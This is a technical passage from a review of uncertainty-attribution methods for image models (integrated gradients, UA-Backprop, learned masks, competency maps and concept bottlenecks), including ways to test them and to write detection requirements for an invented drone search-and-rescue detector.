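A CLUE map shows how two images differ, but its values do not add up to the uncertainty. Perez and colleagues combined CLUE's search with integrated gradients to get values that do. For a path x(α) that runs from a reference image x⁰ at α = 0 to the real image at α = 1, the contribution of pixel i is

aᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂H/∂xᵢ) × (dxᵢ/dα) dα

and the contributions of all pixels add up to H(x) − H(x⁰). With a black reference, H(x⁰) could be anything. Perez and colleagues instead search for a reference that resembles the original, belongs to the same predicted class and has almost no entropy. The contributions then add up to nearly the whole of H(x), a property called completeness, which Shapley values share.

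Suppose the hypothetical detector scores a figure at 0.6, which corresponds to an entropy of 0.97 bits. The map might attribute 0.60 bits to the edge of the boulder, 0.45 to the person's legs and −0.08 to everything else. The negative value means the rest of the image lowers the uncertainty.

The attribution depends on both the reference image and the path from it to the input image. If the two are blended directly, the intermediate images look like double exposures. Perez and colleagues instead move in a straight line between the lists of numbers that the autoencoder uses to represent the two images, and decode each point, so every image along the way looks plausible. They finish with a short direct blend to correct for the autoencoder's errors.

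The explanation can change abruptly when the predicted class changes, because the reference must belong to that class. With a score of 0.6 for "person", the reference is an image with a clearer person. If the score drops to 0.4 in the next frame, the reference becomes an image without a person, and the map may look quite different even though the scene has hardly changed.

Perez and colleagues tested the maps by blurring the pixels that contributed most and measuring how much of the entropy disappeared. They used MNIST, small pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST), and celebrity portraits (CelebA) in which networks had to recognise features such as smiles. The table gives the percentage of entropy removed:

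| Method | Digits, 5% of pixels blurred | Clothes, 5% | Smiles, 10% | Bags under eyes, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 50.8 | 19.6 | 8.5 | 13.1 |
| The same with a low-entropy reference | 87.2 | 43.1 | 21.5 | 17.9 |
| Low-entropy reference and decoded path | 86.6 | 38.6 | 38.9 | 23.3 |
| CLUE | 28.9 | 7.6 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

For digits and clothes, all of the improvement came from the better reference. The decoded path helped only with faces, and even there most of the entropy remained. A photograph of a hillside is harder to generate than a centred face, so the method would probably need a much better generative model before it could help the rescue service.

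### Maps for ensembles

Wang and colleagues designed UA-Backprop to work without a generative model or a search. It uses an ensemble and passes the uncertainty backwards through each network.

It first divides the uncertainty among the classes. For the two networks that output 0.9 and 0.1 for "person", the mutual information is 0.531 bits, and each of the two classes ("person" and "no person") receives half. In each network, the method then passes these amounts to the raw outputs that the softmax function converts into probabilities. The shares always add up to one, so nothing gets lost. Finally, it makes an ordinary heat map for each raw output, scales it so that its values add up to one, and combines the maps:

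M(x) = (1/S) Σₛ Σᵢ Uᵢₛ Mᵢₛ(x)

S is the number of networks, Uᵢₛ is the uncertainty assigned to raw output i of network s, and Mᵢₛ is that output's scaled heat map. The values in the resulting map sum to the total uncertainty, but the scaling guarantees this for any map, even one with the same value at every pixel, so this completeness is not evidence that the map highlights the right pixels. All the values are positive, so unlike the maps of Perez and colleagues, these maps cannot show what makes the model more certain.

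Wang and colleagues repeated the blurring test for epistemic uncertainty on MNIST, photographed house numbers (SVHN), and small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). On average, UA-Backprop removed 61 per cent of the uncertainty, compared with 58 per cent for a version of integrated gradients that starts from a blurred image. The simpler integrated gradients method did better on house numbers, removing 90 per cent of the uncertainty with 5 per cent of the pixels blurred, compared with 76 per cent for UA-Backprop.

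CLUE removed 87 per cent of the uncertainty on MNIST in this test, three times as much as in Perez and colleagues' test with the same share of pixels blurred. The two tests used different networks and measured different kinds of uncertainty, so a method's score in one such test is weak evidence of its score in another.

UA-Backprop's maps were also used during training to make networks give more attention to some areas of an image than to others. With only 500 to 4,000 training images, this raised average accuracy from 48.8 to 51.4 per cent. Maps from the seven other methods raised it to between 49.3 and 50.7 per cent, so the best of them achieved more than half of that gain.

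Wang, Biswas and Ji, in *Optimization-based Uncertainty Attribution Via Learning Informative Perturbations*, presented at a conference in 2024, went back to changing the image. Covering a region with a blank patch tends to raise the uncertainty, even if that region was the problem. Their method therefore learns how strongly to blur the image and which regions to replace with the blurred version. It minimises

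U((1 − M) × x + M × x̂) + λ‖M‖

where U is the uncertainty, x̂ is the blurred image, and the mask M is 1 where the blurred version replaces the original and 0 elsewhere. The last term keeps the mask small. To get meaningful regions, they build the mask from segments found by the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that outlines the objects and parts in an image.

They tested it on images with a known problem. They pasted a patch from a training image into each test image, kept the 500 images per collection whose uncertainty rose most, and checked whether a box around the strongest attributions overlapped the patch with an IoU above 0.5. The table shows the percentage of patches found:

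| Method | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| UA-Backprop | 17.8 | 25.8 | 69.5 |
| Shapley values for segments | 67.0 | 79.4 | 28.0 |
| Learned mask over segments | 70.0 | 83.0 | 63.5 |

Most of the success comes from the segments, which raised the share of patches that the basic mask method found in CIFAR-10 from 29 to 64 per cent. The test probably favours methods that use segments, because a pasted square has sharp, straight edges that a segmentation model can easily outline. On the large photographs of PartImageNet, UA-Backprop found more patches and took about 10 seconds per image instead of 103.

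Blurring, like near darkness, can also lower the entropy by making the detector miss the person. The mask would then correctly mark the figure as the cause of the uncertainty, but the result would not help a search team. An analyst should check both the score and the entropy after the change.

### Unfamiliar objects

Sometimes the useful discovery is that an image contains something the network has never seen. Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image*, compared five ways to find such regions. They start from a competency score, an estimate of the probability that the classifier is right:

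competency = P(right class, if the image resembles the training data) × P(image resembles the training data)

Cropping calculates the uncertainty score separately for each cell of a grid. Masking keeps one segment visible and hides the rest, while perturbation alters one segment and checks whether the score rises. The gradient method measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel and averages this over each segment. The reconstruction method hides a segment and uses an autoencoder to fill it in from the features that the classifier uses. A large reconstruction error suggests that the segment is unfamiliar.

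There were three test collections. In the first, a classifier that knew only an empty simulated Moon saw astronauts and buildings. In the second, a classifier for German speed limits of 30 km/h and above saw signs for 20, so the unfamiliar part was the digit 2. In the third, a classifier that knew the woods and lawns of a park saw the area around its pavilion. The table gives the percentage of all pixels that each method labelled correctly as familiar or unfamiliar, followed in brackets by the percentage of unfamiliar pixels that it found:

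| Method | Moon | Speed limits | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 71.3 (70.0) | 22.2 (54.4) | 37.8 (48.5) |
| Masking | 84.0 (33.1) | 47.6 (20.3) | 34.5 (29.0) |
| Perturbation | 83.5 (29.7) | 83.8 (32.2) | 37.7 (22.5) |
| Gradients | 82.2 (51.3) | 84.0 (61.0) | 77.1 (81.1) |
| Reconstruction | 96.2 (88.9) | 92.2 (58.1) | 75.6 (79.4) |

Reconstruction did best overall, but its 92.2 per cent for speed limits is not a strong result. The published rates imply that the digit covered only about 3 or 4 per cent of the pixels, so a method that marked nothing would have scored about 96 per cent. Only 26 per cent of the pixels that reconstruction marked belonged to the digit. Pohland and Tomlin point out that a 2 looks much like the familiar 3, and that parts of the background may have been less familiar to the network than the 2.

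Reconstruction finds unfamiliar pixels without using the competency score, whereas the gradient method shows which pixels the score depends on. The test measured how well each method found unfamiliar pixels, which favoured reconstruction. Using both methods on the park images raised the share of unfamiliar pixels found to 90 per cent. Ten ordinary heat-map methods did much worse on the Moon images, finding at most 39 per cent of the unfamiliar pixels.

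For the drone, reconstruction might pick out a tarpaulin or a rescue sled that never appeared in training. Reconstruction took about 0.1 seconds or less per image on a laptop-class processor, fast enough to run during a flight. It would be less helpful for a familiar object in poor light. Pohland and Tomlin chose images with clearly unfamiliar objects or areas and left image brightness to future work.

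### From a region to a named factor

Suppose a heat map for the example drone marks a patch where a person lies beside a boulder. The patch is dark, its rocky texture resembles the person's clothes, the boulder hides one leg, and the person appears small in the image. Any of these factors could produce the same map. Each has a different remedy (more light, a thermal camera, another viewing angle or a lower flight), so the service still has to find out which factor raised the uncertainty.

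Dusk is even harder to identify from a map, because it has no specific location in the image. If the detector gives the same person a score of 0.96 by day and 0.6 at dusk, the entropy rises from 0.24 bits to 0.97. A complete map divides each total among the pixels, and both maps may mark the person's outline, with larger values at dusk. The extra 0.73 bits are due to dusk if nothing else changed, but subtracting the two entropies gives that figure without a map.

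Terrain has a location in the image, so an analyst can add up the attributions that fall on rock, grass and forest. These totals need correcting for area. If rock receives 66 per cent of the attribution but covers 60 per cent of the image, its pixels contribute only slightly more than average. Even the corrected totals show where the uncertainty appears and may not identify its cause, since a person lying on grass might be easier to find if the rocks in the background were gone.

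The service can test the possible causes separately by editing only the marked patch. Suppose brightening the patch lowers the entropy from 0.97 to 0.90 bits, while replacing the rock around the person with grass lowers it to 0.45 and raises the score. Texture then looks more important than darkness in this image. The service could measure how strongly people stand out from their surroundings in all its images, add that measurement to the metadata, and test whether it predicts misses on other flights.

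That last step is necessary because the image experiments described so far used classifiers, which give an answer for every image. When a detector draws no box around a person, there is no entropy to map for that person, and the complete miss might have a different cause.

### Models that name the source

Some networks divide their uncertainty into named parts from the start. Woo (2026), in *The frame-level leakage trap*, built one for intrinsic image decomposition, the task of separating the colour of surfaces from the light that falls on them. The network represents an image as

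I = R × S + N

where R is the reflectance (how much light the surface reflects), S is the shading, and N is whatever the product leaves out, such as shiny highlights. Woo calls this remainder non-Lambertian, because a Lambertian surface is perfectly matte. For each pixel, the network also predicts three variances, which Woo names texture, lighting and non-Lambertian uncertainty.

These names sound like the factors that the rescue service wants. But training fits only the sum of the three variances to the error in the reconstructed image, with essentially the same loss that Iversen and colleagues used for a single variance:

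σ² = σ²_texture + σ²_lighting + σ²_non-Lambertian

This loss doesn't specify which output should represent which source, so it would stay the same if the network swapped its texture and lighting outputs. The output names therefore need to be checked afterwards.

Woo made that check on MPI Sintel, an animated film whose makers supply the true reflectance and shading. The network trained on 18 scenes, and the test used 5 others. If the names are right, each uncertainty should follow the error in its own component most closely. These are the correlations:

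| Uncertainty | Reflectance error | Shading error | Non-Lambertian error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.16 |
| Lighting | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Non-Lambertian | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.67 |

Woo concludes that all three outputs specialise, but the figures support this only for the non-Lambertian output. The lighting output follows the non-Lambertian error more closely than it follows the shading error, and it predicts reflectance errors better than the texture output does.

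The non-Lambertian part includes motion blur and atmospheric effects as well as highlights, because Woo calculated its true value from the difference between two versions of the film, which contains all three. Someone studying the drone would want to separate blur from mist, since flying more slowly reduces only the blur.

On three real photographs, the non-Lambertian uncertainty had correlations of 0.44, 0.04 and 0.75 with the network's own estimate of the non-Lambertian part. There was no true value to compare with, and three photographs are too few to show that the pattern holds outside the film. The total uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.13 with the error, but keeping only the 25 per cent of pixels with the lowest uncertainty cut the average squared error by 77 per cent. This result supports the total uncertainty but not its division into sources. The errors measured were also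 in separating colour from light, and these may not occur where a detector misses people.

Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, get their names from people instead. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for concepts that annotators have labelled, then predicts the class from those scores alone. In this version, each class has a prototype, a list of ones and zeros for the concepts that should be present or absent. The model chooses the class with the smallest distance

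d = Σₖ |cₖ − pₖ|

where cₖ is the score for concept k and pₖ is its value in the prototype. Each term in the sum is that concept's share of the uncertainty. In the example that Zhang and colleagues give, eight concepts produce a distance of 1.4. The largest share, 0.5, comes from a concept that should be absent but has a score of 0.5, and the next largest, 0.3, comes from one that should be present but has a score of only 0.7.

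The model then uses conformal prediction to list every class whose distance is below a limit set on separate calibration images. An empty list indicates that the image fits no class. The conformal guarantee applies only to the list of classes, so the model may still divide the distance incorrectly among the concepts.

The distance also measures something different from entropy. If the model assigns probability 1 to a concept that is absent from the prototype, that concept adds 1 to the distance, twice as much as a concept with probability 0.5. The shares are therefore best read as mismatches with a typical example of the class.

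A concept such as "visible arms" suits this design because it helps to tell a person from a boulder. Dusk is unsuitable because people can appear in any light. If the prototype for "person" had a zero for dusk, any image clearly taken at dusk would have about 1 added to its distance, even when the detector found the person easily. To learn whether dusk makes the detector less certain, the service should leave dusk out of the prototypes and compare the distances for images of the same people by day and at dusk.

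## Checking whether an attribution is correct

Suppose the rescue service's analysis ranks small object size first and dusk second, and the pilots say they expected this. Their agreement is weak evidence that the ranking is correct, because they would probably have expected the same ranking for any detector, including one that fails mainly because of motion blur.

Heat maps can also look right without describing the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) included a simple edge filter, which marks sharp changes in brightness, among the heat-map methods it compared. The filter never uses the network, but its maps resemble those of several real methods.

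A ranking of recorded conditions may reflect the surrogate model rather than the detector. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns that correlated inputs can bias both the surrogate and the explanation of it. In an experiment with gene activity, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* found that marginal Shapley values identified more of the relevant inputs when the model spread credit among correlated inputs than when it used only a few. If dusk and rock often occur together, two surrogates for the same drone detector could rank them differently. A ranking can also reflect the dataset. For example, wind direction may rank highly only because it identifies the few drives that were hard for other reasons.

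According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. The methods can disagree, so an analyst who tries several may well find one that gives the expected answer.

### Flipping and blurring tests

The most common way to test an attribution is to blur the highest-ranked pixels and measure how much of the uncertainty disappears, as Perez and colleagues did with heat maps. The equivalent for tabular data is feature flipping, which replaces the highest-ranked inputs with other values.

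Suppose an image from the invented drone has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Blurring the three patches that one heat map ranks highest, one after another, lowers the entropy to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. A second map ranks the same patches in a different order, which gives 0.90, 0.80 and 0.20. The average of the three values is 0.33 for the first map and 0.63 for the second. This average is essentially the area under the curve of uncertainty as patches are blurred, and a map with a smaller area scores better.

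One way to check an attribution map is to blur the patch it marks as the source of uncertainty and measure whether the detector's uncertainty falls. A correct map can score badly on this test because the altered image may be unusual enough to cause uncertainty itself. For example, if the training images included no sharp hillsides with one blurred patch, blurring the patch that caused the original uncertainty can remove that source and add another.

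A less complete explanation can also score better on the test. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, attributed the disagreement in an ensemble to single inputs and to pairs of inputs. On seven tabular datasets, leaving out the pairs improved the average flipping score from 0.284 to 0.269. They suggest that the information about pairs becomes less reliable as the altered case moves away from the original.

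Tomsett and colleagues tested attribution methods by replacing pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours. They found that details such as this choice can significantly change a method's score, and concluded that rankings of methods based on these tests can be untrustworthy.

Bley and colleagues tried to keep the altered cases realistic by drawing each replacement from values that fit the remaining inputs. This causes a different problem when factors are related. In the earlier example with only small people, a replacement for "dusk" that fits a person on rock will be "dusk" again 90 per cent of the time, so the surrogate's expected miss rate falls only from 0.40 to 0.376. It would fall to 0.28 if the replacement came from the whole dataset.

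Another remedy is to retrain the model on altered images, so that they are no longer unusual to it. Tomsett and colleagues describe one such method, RemOve And Retrain, but point out that it requires a lot of computing and can't assess an individual heat map.

A flipping test can be misleading even when it correctly describes the model. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that the test assigns importance to suppressors, which are inputs that carry no information about the answer on their own but help the model correct another input. For example, the detector might use the brightness of an empty slope to correct for the general light level. Covering the slope would then change the output, even though the slope does not make the person hard to find.

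Iversen and colleagues used a version of this test that does not require the uncertainty to fall. They added noise to the three inputs ranked highest and checked whether the predicted variance became less correlated with the model's errors. On a dataset with 13,750 cases, the rank correlation between variance and squared error fell by 0.171 for SHAP and 0.025 for CLUE. On a dataset of only 1,599 red wines, the change was close to zero for every method, so the test could not separate good methods from bad ones.

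For recorded conditions, these tests change the surrogate's inputs but not the image, so a good result shows only that the attribution describes the surrogate.

### Five properties and eight metrics

*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a framework for testing uncertainty attributions for five properties. Four come from earlier work on explaining predictions. The paper adds the fifth, conveyance, which is whether a known increase in uncertainty is attributed to the right input.

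| Property | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Feature flipping | Area under the curve of uncertainty as the highest-ranked inputs are replaced |
| Consistency | Repeatability | Average similarity between attributions of the same input with different random seeds |
| Continuity | Relative input stability | Largest relative change in the attribution divided by the relative change in the input |
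| Compactness | Complexity | Entropy of the inputs' shares of the attribution |
| Conveyance | Relative rank improvement | Rise in an input's rank after the tester makes it unusual |
| Conveyance | Uncertainty conveyance similarity | Similarity between the attribution and a mathematical approximation of it |

Repeatability and conveyance similarity each have two versions, for a total of eight metrics. One uses cosine similarity, which compares the overall pattern of values, and the other uses Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only their order.

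To measure continuity, Schiller and colleagues made 50 slightly altered copies of each input and kept those with almost the same uncertainty. If a 1 per cent change in the input changes the attribution by 20 per cent, the continuity score is 20. Complexity is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is input i's share of the attribution. It is 0 if one input has the whole attribution and ln n if all n inputs have equal shares.

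Rank improvement is

(r − r′) / r

where r is the input's rank before the change and r′ its rank afterwards. Moving from eighth place to second gives 0.75. For tables, the tester sets one input to its average plus four standard deviations. For images, the tester inverts the colours of small patches.

The last metric needs a formula for how randomness inside the network affects the explanation. With dropout, which switches off each unit with probability p, the approximate attribution of input i is

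uᵢ = p(1 − p) Σⱼ (Jᵢⱼ aⱼ)²

where aⱼ is the output of unit j and Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly that unit affects the explanation for input i.

The tested attributions all came from the method of Bley and colleagues, which runs several versions of a network, explains each version's output, and uses the variance of each input's contribution as its attribution. If a shadow raises the score in half the versions and lowers it in the others, the shadow gets a large attribution. Schiller and colleagues created the versions with dropout or with dropconnect, which switches off connections instead of units. They combined these with several explanation methods and tested 100 cases in each of five rounds, using the MNIST digits and a table of wine measurements with 11 inputs.

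These are the main results for wine with dropout. LIME fits a simple model to randomly altered copies of the input, and the Shapley values are estimated from random samples.

| Metric | Better | LRP | Integrated gradients | Shapley values | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping | Lower | 1.115 | 1.119 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Repeatability, cosine | Higher | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
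| Repeatability, rank | Higher | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Relative input stability | Lower | 24.1 | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Complexity | Lower | 1.722 | 1.704 | 2.378 | 2.356 |
| Rank improvement | Higher | 0.715 | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |
| Conveyance similarity, rank | Higher | 0.875 | 0.899 | 0.041 | 0.156 |

The Shapley values score best on continuity but badly on almost every other measure. Their complexity score is 2.378, close to the maximum of 2.398 for 11 inputs, which means that the attribution is spread almost evenly across the inputs. They score well on continuity because an even spread hardly changes when the input does. The cosine measure also rates the attributions as similar in every run, although the order of the inputs is close to random.

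This result is not evidence against Shapley values in general, because the method treats all variation between explanations as uncertainty in the network, including the random error from sampling Shapley values. Schiller and colleagues had expected the method to fail for this reason. Exact Shapley values for a tree-based surrogate have no sampling error.

The rank improvement scores are hard to interpret because an input can gain at most 1 by rising but loses 2 by falling from first place to third. If the order of the 11 inputs were random before and after the change, the average score would be about −0.65, so the Shapley values did roughly as well as chance. The high score for integrated gradients may be partly an artifact of the test, because the method multiplies by the input's distance from a reference value and the test moves the input far from its average.

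An attribution method can give the same wrong answer every time, so repeatability does not show that its attributions are correct. On MNIST, every method had a rank repeatability of 1.000, but every rank improvement score was negative. Schiller and colleagues are unsure whether the negative scores come from bad attributions or from a metric that works poorly on images.

Schiller and colleagues also checked the metrics. On the wine dataset, feature flipping ranked the methods in much the same order from case to case, with an average correlation of 0.845. On MNIST this fell to 0.261. The two conveyance metrics were almost uncorrelated on both datasets. Schiller and colleagues conclude that no single metric is enough, because each captures a different aspect of quality and its reliability varies between datasets. They present the experiments as illustrations, and neither dataset contains photographs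 of scenes or records of conditions such as lighting. The rescue service can use the same properties but needs its own tests for claims about dusk or terrain.

### Planting a known cause

The most direct test is to introduce a known cause and see whether the method finds it. The service can copy its test set, add noise only to the images taken over rock, and repeat the whole analysis. Because every noisy image has a clean copy, the service can count the extra misses the noise caused.

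Suppose the noise adds 0.10 to the miss rate of everyone on rock. In the example with only small people, half of them are on rock, so the noise raises the average miss rate by 0.05. For a person on rock at dusk, the other 0.05 is the amount to divide between the factors, and all of it should go to terrain. If the surrogate learns the change exactly, the two versions of the Shapley value divide it as follows:

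| Version | Added to terrain | Added to light |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.05 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The conditional version attributes 40 per cent of the planted effect to light, because dusk and rock usually occur together. The test measures this misattribution on the service's own mix of flights, which a general comparison of methods could not do. The planted effect should be about as large as the effects the service wants to study, since almost any method would detect a huge one.

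Adding noise only to the test images is a good way to test attributions of failure probability, but it isn't a clean test for aleatoric uncertainty. If the detector never saw such noise in training, part of the resulting uncertainty is epistemic. To introduce an aleatoric cause, the service would also have to add the noise to the rock images in the training set.

Bley and colleagues deliberately created a known cause of epistemic uncertainty by leaving a gap in the training data. They removed every image with eyeglasses, trained five networks to classify portraits as male or female, and then fine-tuned copies of the networks on the removed images. Before fine-tuning, the heat maps attributed much of the uncertainty to the glasses, and this share fell clearly afterwards. A second test with hats gave a similar result. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points in each test, so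 the gap would have been hard to detect from overall accuracy.

They used the 100 test images whose uncertainty fell most after fine-tuning. The glasses or hats were therefore probably the cause, but the test doesn't show how well the method works when the cause is weaker. In tests by Iversen and colleagues, CLUE's top five inputs included 85 per cent of the planted ones among the 200 cases with the highest uncertainty, but only 5 per cent among 200 random cases. The service should therefore check people who are easy to find as well as those who are hard to find.

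A team should also add a factor that cannot affect the model's uncertainty, such as a random label, A or B, for each flight. It can repeat the analysis with, say, 200 different sets of labels. If the random label is often assigned as much of the uncertainty as lighting is, the flights are too few or too different from one another to support a claim about lighting.

### Testing a prediction on new images

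A planted cause tests only the attribution method. To check a particular conclusion about the drone, the service should use it to predict a miss rate, write the prediction down, and then collect new images to test the prediction.

The best tests are those for which rival explanations predict different results. Suppose the analysis cannot show whether dusk or rock causes the extra misses among people who appear small in the image. The service can fly at dusk over grass. The miss rate should be about 0.40 if dusk is the cause and about 0.16 if rock is. About 50 independent attempts to detect a person would usually be enough to distinguish these rates. A result near 0.28 would suggest that both factors contribute or that an unrecorded factor does.

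Edited images can give an answer sooner, but only to the extent that the edit resembles the real condition. If the prediction is about the detector's scores rather than its misses, the service also has to check that those scores are calibrated in the new condition.

### Repeating over seeds and measures

Two detectors with the same design and training data can differ because training starts from random numbers. If the service trains five detectors with different seeds and size ranks above light in all five, the ranking probably comes from the design and the data. If the order changes, the service can make a claim only about the detector it tested.

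Repetition matters most where the detector's uncertainty is high. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that removing the inputs SHAP ranked highest barely changed the model's prediction in cases with high epistemic uncertainty, which suggests that SHAP had not found the inputs that mattered. The experiment tested explanations of predictions rather than of uncertainty, but a surrogate may have the same problem for combinations of conditions with little data.

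The service should also repeat the analysis with different targets, such as misses, scores and mutual information. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford-Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual division into two kinds of uncertainty cannot express all the quantities that researchers want to study. Factors may therefore rank differently for different targets even when the analysis is correct. For example, dusk may cause many misses without raising mutual information if all the detectors in an ensemble fail in the same way. The service should report both results and state which one its decision depends on.

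### Resampling whole flights

Every attribution also needs an interval that reflects how much independent data supports it. Neighbouring frames show the same person, slope and light, so 2,000 frames from 20 flights contain far less information than 2,000 independent images.

The design effect measures the loss. For flights of equal length, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of frames per flight and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two frames from the same flight. With m = 100 and an invented ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The effective sample size is 2,000 / 10.9, or about 183.

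For a miss rate of 0.40, treating the frames as independent would give a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.02. With an effective sample of 183, it is about ±0.07. More frames from the same flights would hardly help:

| Flights | Frames per flight | Total frames | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 183 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 198 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 339 |

The formula applies to a simple average such as a miss rate. For an attribution, the service can estimate uncertainty with the bootstrap. It draws 20 flights at random from the 20 it has, allowing repeats, and includes every frame from each flight drawn. It then retrains the surrogate, recalculates the attribution, and repeats the whole process perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. For the ranking, the service can count how often size comes out above light.

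This procedure also accounts for whether a factor varies within flights or between them. If every flight films both large and small people, anything that makes one flight difficult affects both groups, so the comparison between them can be fairly precise. Light usually stays the same throughout a short flight, so the interval for its effect will tend to be wider. If several flights share an evening, a hillside and the same volunteers, the service should resample whole evenings.

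Resampling can't make up for having too few flights. If only 4 of the 20 were at dusk, about 1 per cent of the samples would contain no dusk flight at all. Drawing the day and dusk flights separately avoids this, but four flights allow only 35 different combinations, and the interval would probably be too narrow. The service would need more dusk flights to learn much about how light affects the model's uncertainty.

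## Turning attributions into requirements

Suppose the rescue service has confirmed that its invented detector misses 40 of every 100 small people at dusk, and that both the light and the size contribute. It can use this finding in four ways:

| Use | Example for small people at dusk | What the service must know |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the ODD | At dusk, fly no higher than 66 metres above the ground | Whether flying lower reduces the misses |
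| Data requirement | Collect 2,000 dusk images of people 15 to 30 pixels long, from at least 40 flights | Whether more such images reduce the misses |
| Performance requirement | Miss at most 10 in 100 of these people per pass | How many misses the service can accept |
| Runtime check with a fallback | If it is dusk and a person would appear shorter than 30 pixels, do not mark the slope as searched | Whether the drone can measure these conditions in flight |

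The 66-metre limit assumes the camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, with images reaching the network at full resolution. From that height, a child 1 metre long spans just over the 30-pixel boundary between small and large. An adult 1.7 metres long spans 30 pixels from 113 metres, so the height limit depends on the size of the missing person.

The runtime check can't rely on the detector's score, because a missed person may have no score. But the drone can measure its height above the ground and calculate the sun's elevation without detecting anyone, so the check can use these values to flag risky conditions. An uncertainty wrapper can do the same and also provide a bound on the failure rate.

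### What the kind of uncertainty suggests

The usual rule is to collect more data when the uncertainty is epistemic, and to use a better sensor, a lower altitude or an operating limit when it is aleatoric. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022) are more cautious in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*. They write that aleatoric uncertainty may require changes to how a team collects data or to the task itself, and that the two kinds are often hard to tell apart because real training sets are very sparse samples of the possible images.

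A learning curve directly tests whether more data would help. The service trains the detector with a quarter, half and then all of its dusk images, and measures the miss rate for small people at dusk each time. Rates of 0.55, 0.47 and 0.40 would suggest that more images will help, while rates of 0.41, 0.40 and 0.40 would suggest that they won't.

Even then, the drone may not need a new camera, because the curve can be flat when the software shrinks each frame before the network processes it. More training data can't restore the detail lost this way, but the camera did record it. The service could cut each frame into full-resolution tiles, which takes more computing but no new hardware.

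If the apparent noise comes from disputed labels on old footage, the remedy is to film volunteers in known positions. If the uncertainty is epistemic but nobody can safely collect the data, for example in a snowstorm, the service needs an operating limit, even though training on such data would help in principle.

The rule does not help when every network in an ensemble confidently misses the same people, because neither kind of uncertainty is high.

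### From a hazard to a number

The acceptable number of misses should be based on the harm a miss can cause, because the kind of uncertainty does not determine it. In an aircraft example from *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), a camera system warns pilots on the ground when they approach a "no entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the system to overlook a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

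The detector gets 12 images of the sign before it is too late to brake, and the system confirms the sign if at least 6 images contain a detection. It therefore fails when the detector misses the sign in 7 or more images. If the misses are independent and each has probability p, the probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ_{i=7}^{12} C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

This reaches the limit of 0.0002 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.10, which leaves some margin.

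The independence assumption matters a great deal when conditions vary. Suppose the miss rate per image is 0.40 on the one fifth of approaches that take place at dusk and 0.025 on the rest. The average is still 0.10, so the detector meets the requirement. But the probability of 7 or more misses is about 0.16 at dusk and about 0.03 over all approaches, and the latter is roughly 160 times the limit. This is a strong reason to write a separate requirement for each important condition cell.

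For the drone, suppose the service decides that a search may miss at most 5 of every 100 people on a slope before the team rules the slope out. The drone makes two passes from different directions, but in the same dusk light and over the same boulders, so a person missed on the first pass is more likely to be missed on the second. If the second pass finds only half of the people the first one missed, the limit on the miss rate per pass is 0.10. If the passes were independent, the limit would be about 0.22, because 0.22 × 0.22 is about 0.05.

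### Writing the requirement

"The detector shall work in low light" would be a bad requirement because it doesn't define what counts as working. A supplier could test only large people at dusk, report 10 misses in 100 and claim success. The service could test small people, count 40 misses in 100 and reject the same detector.

Sicking and colleagues propose a framework that would prevent this dispute. It has five steps: collect the high-level needs, turn them into measurable criteria, choose a method for estimating uncertainty, decide what to test and how deeply, and run the tests. Each criterion consists of a description of the relevant data, a measure of quality and a threshold. For example, if a car may overtake a cyclist only when it is highly certain of keeping a metre away, the data description would call for scenes with at least one cyclist, mostly in towns and with the cyclist close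 to the car.

The paper recommends that several experts write criteria independently, to reduce gaps, and then check whether a system could meet every criterion without satisfying the original need. A limit on misses alone would fail that check, because a system with a very low score threshold would find nearly everyone but give the operator too many false alarms to handle. The framework is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiment comparing it with other ways of writing requirements.

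A full requirement for small people at dusk could read as follows, with invented figures:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Conditions | The sun is 0 to 6 degrees below the horizon, with at least 5 lux of light on the ground. The person is 15 to 30 pixels long in the image that the network receives, and at least half of the body is visible from above. |
| Bounds | At one fixed score threshold, the detector shall miss at most 10 per cent of people per pass and raise at most 6 false alarms per flight hour. |
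| Definition of "found" | The centre of a predicted box lies within 5 metres of the person on the ground. |
| Rationale | A search may leave at most 5 per cent of people unfound, and the second pass finds about half of those whom the first one misses. |
| Test | Volunteers lie in known positions on grass, rock and forest floor, in equal numbers. The 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate, calculated with whole flights as units, shall be at most 10 per cent. |
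| If the test fails | The drone may search in these conditions, but the service shall not mark the slope as searched. |

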